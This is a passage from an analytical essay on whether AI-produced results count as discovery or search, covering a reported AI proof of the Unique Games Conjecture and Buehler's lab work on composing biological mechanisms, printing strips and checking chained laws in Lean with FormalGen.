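The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. Some puzzles have an assignment that satisfies 99 percent of the constraints, while in others no assignment satisfies more than 1 percent. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard if the variables can take enough different values. This means that no efficient method exists unless a huge class of other problems thought to be hard can also be solved efficiently.

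Proofs in this area often rely on error-correcting codes. A code spreads a proposed solution over a long string, so that checking a few random positions is likely to expose a false solution. Much of the difficulty is in finding a code whose checks have the same restricted form as the puzzle's constraints.

OpenAI released its proof on 6 October, with a version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published messages about the proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described a recursive construction that was neither the long code nor the short code, both already familiar in the field.

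Moshkovitz's account is a first impression. She wrote it on the night after the release and complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. The next day, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. But Lean had checked the proof, and few people are better placed than Moshkovitz to tell whether a code is already in use.

Like OpenAI's system, human experts had recently devised a new code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumors of OpenAI's result on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the students built that proof on a new error-correcting code. Devising a code is thus the kind of contribution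 that specialists make when existing tools aren't enough.

This is strong evidence against the premise as a general claim about AI, but weaker evidence about the AI scientists that Wang and Buehler had in mind in May, which work with measurements and simulations. A new scientific quantity also has to hold up when tested against data, whereas a new mathematical construction needs only a valid proof.

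### Does a new construction within fixed axioms count?

Under the MIT definition, the answer depends on which vocabulary somebody writes down before the proof:

| Starting vocabulary | Status of the new code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's axioms and its rules for making definitions | A definition that the rules already allowed | Search |
| A general type for error-correcting codes | One more code | Search |
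| A separate type for each code in use, with its own tests | A new type with a new test | Discovery |

The top row is the most literal reading. Lean accepted the proof without any change to its axioms or checking rules. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach this one, although no real computer could run long enough. Shalyt and colleagues similarly note that Lean can show that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms but can't detect when the axioms need replacing. They propose a "reverse" prover that would try out provisional axioms, derive testable consequences and revise the axioms when these fail. Wang and Buehler's framework would suit such a system well, because it would record each change of axioms as a change of regime.

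The literal reading is too strict here, as it was for formulas in physics. Under it, even category theory would count as a product of search, because mathematicians can define categories and functors within older set theories.

The bottom row follows the approach of the protein audit, which gave every accepted feature its own type. By that standard, the new code has a better claim to be a discovery than the protein law. The older theorems all remain valid, and the new result depends on the new type. The gate is also stricter, because Lean verifies every step of the argument, while the protein gate only compared two imperfect fits. If the recursive construction starts from familiar operations, as seems likely, old types still lead to the new one. The code would then be no more isolated from the old types than the protein law, and the MIT obstruction wouldn't apply to it either.

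The code doesn't affect Buehler's priority, because it came months after the protein run. But calling the protein law a discovery and the new code a product of search gives the protein law more credit.

The new code may become a lasting concept if other researchers find that it simplifies their own proofs, or it may turn out to have been useful only once. Cao and Yang judged a new term by whether it shortened the solutions to a whole family of problems. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses the more natural half-space code. She also noted that OpenAI had proved the conjecture's main applications without using the conjecture.

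## Buehler's laboratory from August to November 2026: composing mechanisms and checking them by proof

A computer check was enough to establish the Unique Games proof, but a new material also has to work when built. In August 2026, MIT announced that Buehler's laboratory had used category theory to design moving parts, then printed and tested them. In November, the laboratory posted FormalGen, in which agents edit a library of physical mechanisms and Lean checks what follows from them.

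The work announced in August dates from at least 29 April, when Marom, Tibbits and colleagues (2026) described it in *A Category-Theoretic Framework from Biological Mechanics to Engineered Stimulus-Response Systems*. That was a month before Wang and Buehler posted their paper. The design method did not use AI. The researchers plan to add AI models later, according to *Mathematical framework connects biological principles to manufacturable, adaptive materials*, a news story from MIT's civil and environmental engineering department.

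### From pine cones to printed strips

The scales of a pine cone open in dry air and close in damp air. Each scale has layers that swell by different amounts, so a change in humidity bends it. For two equally thick and equally stiff layers, the standard formula for the curvature is:

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\varepsilon}{2h}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference in swelling between the layers and $h$ is the total thickness. If one layer of a 1-millimeter-thick strip swells 1 percentage point more than the other, the strip bends into an arc with a radius of 67 millimeters.

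Marom and colleagues describe the pine cone at five scales, from the cellulose fiber through the lamina, tissue and element to the whole organ. Their printed version is a two-layer strip. The direction in which the printer lays down material determines which way each layer swells, as the direction of the fibers does in the plant.

### The rule for joining two scales

Marom, Zardini and Buehler (2026), in *Compositional Verification for Nature-Derived Material Design*, set out the mathematics. Each object in their category is a system with a state $x$, an environment $e$ and a rule $f(x,e)$ for how fast the state changes. An arrow from the fiber to the lamina translates fiber states into lamina states by a map $\alpha$, and the fiber's environment into the lamina's by a map $\alpha_E$. If $g$ is the lamina's own rule, the translation has to satisfy what they call the simulation condition:

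$$d\alpha_x\bigl(f(x,e)\bigr) = g\bigl(\alpha(x),\ \alpha_E(e)\bigr)$$

On the left, the fiber changes for an instant and $\alpha$ translates the change. On the right, $\alpha$ translates the fiber's state, and the lamina then changes by its own rule. The two sides should agree.

Suppose a fiber contains 10 percent water, would settle at 20 percent in the present humidity, and closes half the remaining gap per hour. It is then gaining 5 percentage points of water per hour. If each point swells the lamina by 0.2 percent, the left-hand side is 1 percent per hour. The lamina is at 2 percent swelling and would settle at 4 percent. If its rule also closes half the gap per hour, the right-hand side is 1 percent per hour and the condition holds. If its rule closed only three-tenths of the gap per hour, the right-hand side would be 0.6 percent per hour and the condition would fail.

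The main theorem is that two translations that each satisfy the condition also satisfy it when joined. The proof takes one line. Let $\beta$ translate lamina states into tissue states, and let $h$ now be the tissue's rule:

$$d(\beta\circ\alpha)(f) = d\beta\bigl(g(\alpha(x),\alpha_E(e))\bigr) = h\bigl(\beta(\alpha(x)),\ \beta_E(\alpha_E(e))\bigr)$$

The first step uses the chain rule from calculus and the condition for $\alpha$, and the second uses the condition for $\beta$. So an engineer who has checked each of the four joints between the five scales doesn't need to check the assembled model.

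The theorem assumes exact equality, which no real material provides. If the response were overestimated by 5 percent at each of the four joints, the error for the whole organ could reach 22 percent. MIT CEE describes category theory as a way of composing systems that is "guaranteed to succeed", but the guarantee applies only to the equations, not to the behavior of the plastic.

### From a behavior to a printer file

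The last part of the method turns the intended behavior into instructions for a printer. A fabrication program consists of a shape and an ordered list of deposits, with notes on material, layer, line direction and printer settings. Marom and colleagues divide these notes into constitutive notes, which determine how the finished part behaves, and process notes, which can vary within limits that depend on the material.

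The map $\pi$ takes each program to the behavior it produces, using only the constitutive notes. The permitted changes to a program are those that do not change this behavior, such as a different process setting within its limits or another material that gives the same behavior. Marom and colleagues prove that a program that produces the intended behavior still produces it after any permitted change, which follows directly from how they define permitted changes.

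The difficult part is deciding which notes belong in which group. If the printing temperature affected how much the plastic later shrinks when heated, it would be a constitutive setting, and treating it as a process setting would invalidate the result even though every theorem still held. Nobody could find the mistake from the final machine code either, because it contains no physics.

### The strip that twists when heated

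The researchers treat the stimulus and the motion as separate components, so that they can combine any stimulus with any motion if the joints between them fit. They used two of each:

| Stimulus | Bending | Twisting |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity | As in a pine cone | As in a wheat awn, the bristle on the grain |
| Heat | Printed strip | Printed strip, designed only by recombining components |

They printed all four designs and compared their behavior with the model's predictions. According to MIT CEE, the strip that twists when heated "performed as the researchers expected". The story includes no measured angles or errors, so it is unclear how closely the designs matched the predictions.

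This was still a better kind of test than any in the protein or fiber-network runs, because the components fixed the design before anyone printed it and the strip could have failed to twist. But it is only one design, and an engineer who already had a strip that bends when heated and another that twists when damp might have guessed how to combine them.

The method would be more impressive on a larger grid. If researchers derive and test one full row and one full column by hand, composition gives the remaining designs. That is only one of the four designs here, but it would be 16 of 25 with five stimuli and five motions. Testing those 16 would also show how often small errors at the joints add up to a failure.

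*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds language-model agents, compares the method with its own and notes that both relate systems by their structure, regardless of what the systems are made of. It does not call the two equivalent, because Marom and colleagues tested their framework by building and measuring things.

### How FormalGen represents a mechanism

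FormalGen turns a mechanism from the scientific literature into a diagram of laws. Each law has inputs, outputs and conditions under which it applies. These conditions are an important addition to the typed signatures in CategoryScienceClaw.

A simplified version of the damp strip shows why. The numbers here are invented:

| Law | Input | Output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling | Gain in water content, $w$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ percent per point of water | $w$ is at most 10 points |
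| Bending | Difference in swelling, $\varepsilon$ | $\kappa = 3\varepsilon/2h$ | $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 percent |

The output of the first law has the right type for the second, so a check on types alone would accept the combination. But a gain of 10 points in water content gives a swelling difference of 2 percent, where the bending law no longer applies. The two laws form a valid chain only for gains of up to 5 points.

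Agents can add, replace and transfer laws. In the example, an agent might add a law that relates the strip's curvature to the size of an opening it covers. It might also replace the swelling law with one for thermal expansion, so that the example would describe a heated strip instead of a damp one, much as in the August project. Or it might transfer the bending law to a seed pod that also has two layers. Each edit can change which chains are valid, so any proof that relied on a replaced law has to pass the check again.

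### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. It applies the same rules whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

For two laws in a row, the conditions go into the statement as assumptions. Suppose the first law gives $y = f(x)$ when condition $P_1(x)$ holds, and the second gives $z = g(y)$ when $P_2(y)$ holds. The joined statement is:

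$$\text{if } P_1(x) \text{ and } P_2(f(x)), \text{ then } z = g(f(x))$$

In the example, $P_1$ requires $w$ to be at most 10 and $P_2$ requires $0.2w$ to be at most 1. To claim that the chain works up to 10 points, an agent would have to prove that $0.2w$ is at most 1 for every $w$ up to 10. That is false, so Lean would reject the proof. A language model reading the papers could easily miss such a mismatch, especially in a chain of five or six laws.

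The proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated laws, but not that the laws hold in a real plant. If the true swelling were 0.3 percent per point of water, the proof would still be correct, but the predicted curvature would be a third too low.

Lean also doesn't check whether a formal law means the same as the sentence in the original paper. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, calls this an "illusion of rigor". Lean accepts statements that leave out a condition, change a bound, or are true only because nothing can meet their assumptions. Zhang's system translated competition problems into Lean and checked both that Lean accepted each translation and that its meaning matched the original. On one set of 175 olympiad problems, 87.4 percent had a translation that passed within four attempts, compared with 19.4 percent for an earlier model.

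When software joins laws automatically, there is a particular risk that nothing can satisfy all their conditions. Suppose the second law in the example described cracking and applied only above 3 percent. The first law never gives more than 2 percent, so no strip could meet both conditions. Lean would still accept the joined statement, along with any other conclusion from the same assumptions. A useful certificate therefore also needs a proof that at least one possible strip satisfies every condition in the chain.

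Contradictory laws cause the same trouble. One paper might report that stiffness falls with fiber angle as $\cos^4\varphi$ and another as $\cos^2\varphi$. At 37° these give 0.41 and 0.64. A chain that assumed both for the same stem could prove that 0.41 equals 0.64, and from that it could prove anything. When an agent replaces a law, it has to remove the old one from the assumptions, although it can keep it in the record.

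### Who checks the laws?

Other projects that put physics into Lean have faced this question too. In *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*, Koppens (2026) describes an AI system that translated a standard textbook on quantum information. It formalized 505 of the 509 items it attempted and corrected 24 errors in the book. The resulting library keeps the postulates of quantum mechanics in a separate layer from the mathematics, and the software enforces this separation, so a reader can see which results depend on which physical assumptions.

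Quantum mechanics suits this approach unusually well because it has a short list of postulates that physicists have tested for a century. A result derived from them inherits much of that support. Laws about swelling tissue or bending stems come from separate studies, often of a few species, and each applies only within its own range of conditions. A Lean proof can connect these laws, but its conclusion is no more reliable than the least reliable law it uses.

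Physlib, a community library of physics in Lean with about 120 contributors, relies on people for this part. Its reviewers check every contribution for physics and readability as well as mathematics (Tooby-Smith, 2026, *Physlib*). Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

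FormalGen's library has 32 mechanisms, few enough for specialists to review every law by hand. This would be worthwhile because one bad law can spoil many chains.

### Nearly 60,000 chains

The 32 mechanisms combine into nearly 60,000 chains. If repeats are allowed, 32 mechanisms can be arranged into 1,024 ordered pairs and 32,768 ordered triples. Even if every one of these worked, they would add up to only 33,792 chains. The total must therefore include chains of at least four mechanisms, unless the same mechanisms can connect in more than one way.

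If a typical chain has four different mechanisms, each mechanism appears in about 7,500 chains on average. A wrong law in one mechanism would affect thousands of predictions, even though each has a valid proof.

When the library grew from 8 mechanisms to 32, the number of certified two-mechanism chains rose 27-fold. This sounds like a large return on a fourfold increase in size, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the library:

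| | 8 mechanisms | 32 mechanisms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs, repeats allowed | 64 | 1,024 | 16-fold |
| Ordered pairs of different mechanisms | 56 | 992 | 17.7-fold |
| Certified two-mechanism chains | | | 27-fold |

The library's growth alone would account for a 16- to 18-fold rise. The rest comes from an increase in the share of pairs that fit together, which became about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. Mechanisms from different organisms may share more quantities than the first eight suggested, or whoever extended the library may have favored mechanisms that would connect. Adding mechanisms drawn at random from a list fixed in advance would help to distinguish these explanations.

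The count also doesn't show how many chains are useful. A valid chain can describe an effect too small to measure, or a combination that isn't found in any organism and that engineers don't want.

### The bending stem

In one of FormalGen's examples, the formula predicts that a stem's bending rigidity rises 2.46-fold, while a simulation gives 2.45. Bending rigidity is the stiffness of the material, $E$, multiplied by a factor for the shape of the cross-section, $I$:

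$$B = E\,I$$

For small deflections, a stem that is 2.46 times as rigid bends 41 percent as far under the same load.

The formula and the simulation differ by only 0.4 percent. A formula usually simplifies the stem, for instance by treating it as a slender beam. If the simulation does not make the same simplification, the agreement is good evidence that the simplification has little effect on the result.

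It is weak evidence about real stems if both calculations assume the same fiber orientations. The $\cos^4\varphi$ rule, which the earlier example of fiber sheets used, gives an idea of how much could go wrong. Suppose the fibers of a stem start at 37° to its length and end up parallel to it, with no change in the cross-section. The rule then gives a rise in rigidity of:

$$\frac{\cos^4 0^\circ}{\cos^4 37^\circ} = \frac{1}{0.407} = 2.46$$

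A simulation with fibers at the same two angles should give nearly the same answer. But if the fibers in the real stem had started at 32°, its rigidity would have risen only 1.93-fold. The formula and the simulation would still agree, but both would be 27 percent too high. Running the simulation on a finer grid wouldn't help, because both calculations would still use the wrong starting angle.

A proper test would measure the angles in a set of stems, bend the stems, and compare the results with predictions made beforehand. The laboratory could also test the formula by using the printing method from the August project to make two stems with the same shape and material but different, known line directions. That would check the mechanics, but researchers would still need to measure plants to establish what the fibers do in a living stem.

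### Search by the May definition

Under Wang and Buehler's definition, composing laws from a fixed library is search, because each chain is only a new path inside a fixed schema. Without a new law, the nearly 60,000 chains make up the space to search, and the stem prediction is one result of searching it. The strip that twists when heated also came from search, since the researchers recombined components they already had.

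The strip is still just as valuable, because it worked as predicted when the researchers built it, and the protein law has not yet passed a comparable test.

An agent's edits are harder to classify. Wang and Buehler count new operations as new vocabulary, so a coupling law that links two quantities no earlier law connected would qualify if it passed the gate and the old evidence was kept. Transferring an existing law to a second mechanism would be search if the library already had all the necessary types. Replacing one law with another that has the same inputs and outputs could be search or new vocabulary, depending on how finely the schema divides its types, as in the protein run.

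The residual gives only limited help with a coupling law because it would consist of the law itself, as with the multiplication in the protein formula.

The protein audit judged a result by a schema written afterward. A library like FormalGen's offers a way to avoid this. A dated copy of a Lean library would show which laws were available before an agent's edit, and anyone could check whether those laws already implied the new one. If they did, the agent would have found only a consequence of the existing laws.

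If they didn't, the new law would still need evidence from outside Lean. An agent could add a law that a stem's rigidity doubles every time somebody photographs it, and Lean would correctly deduce that ten photographs make the stem 1,024 times as rigid. Given measurements of photographed stems, Builder/Breaker's gate would reject the law for fitting them badly. A system that used both the gate and Lean could require each new law to predict measurements before it enters the library, then use Lean to work out what the laws imply together.
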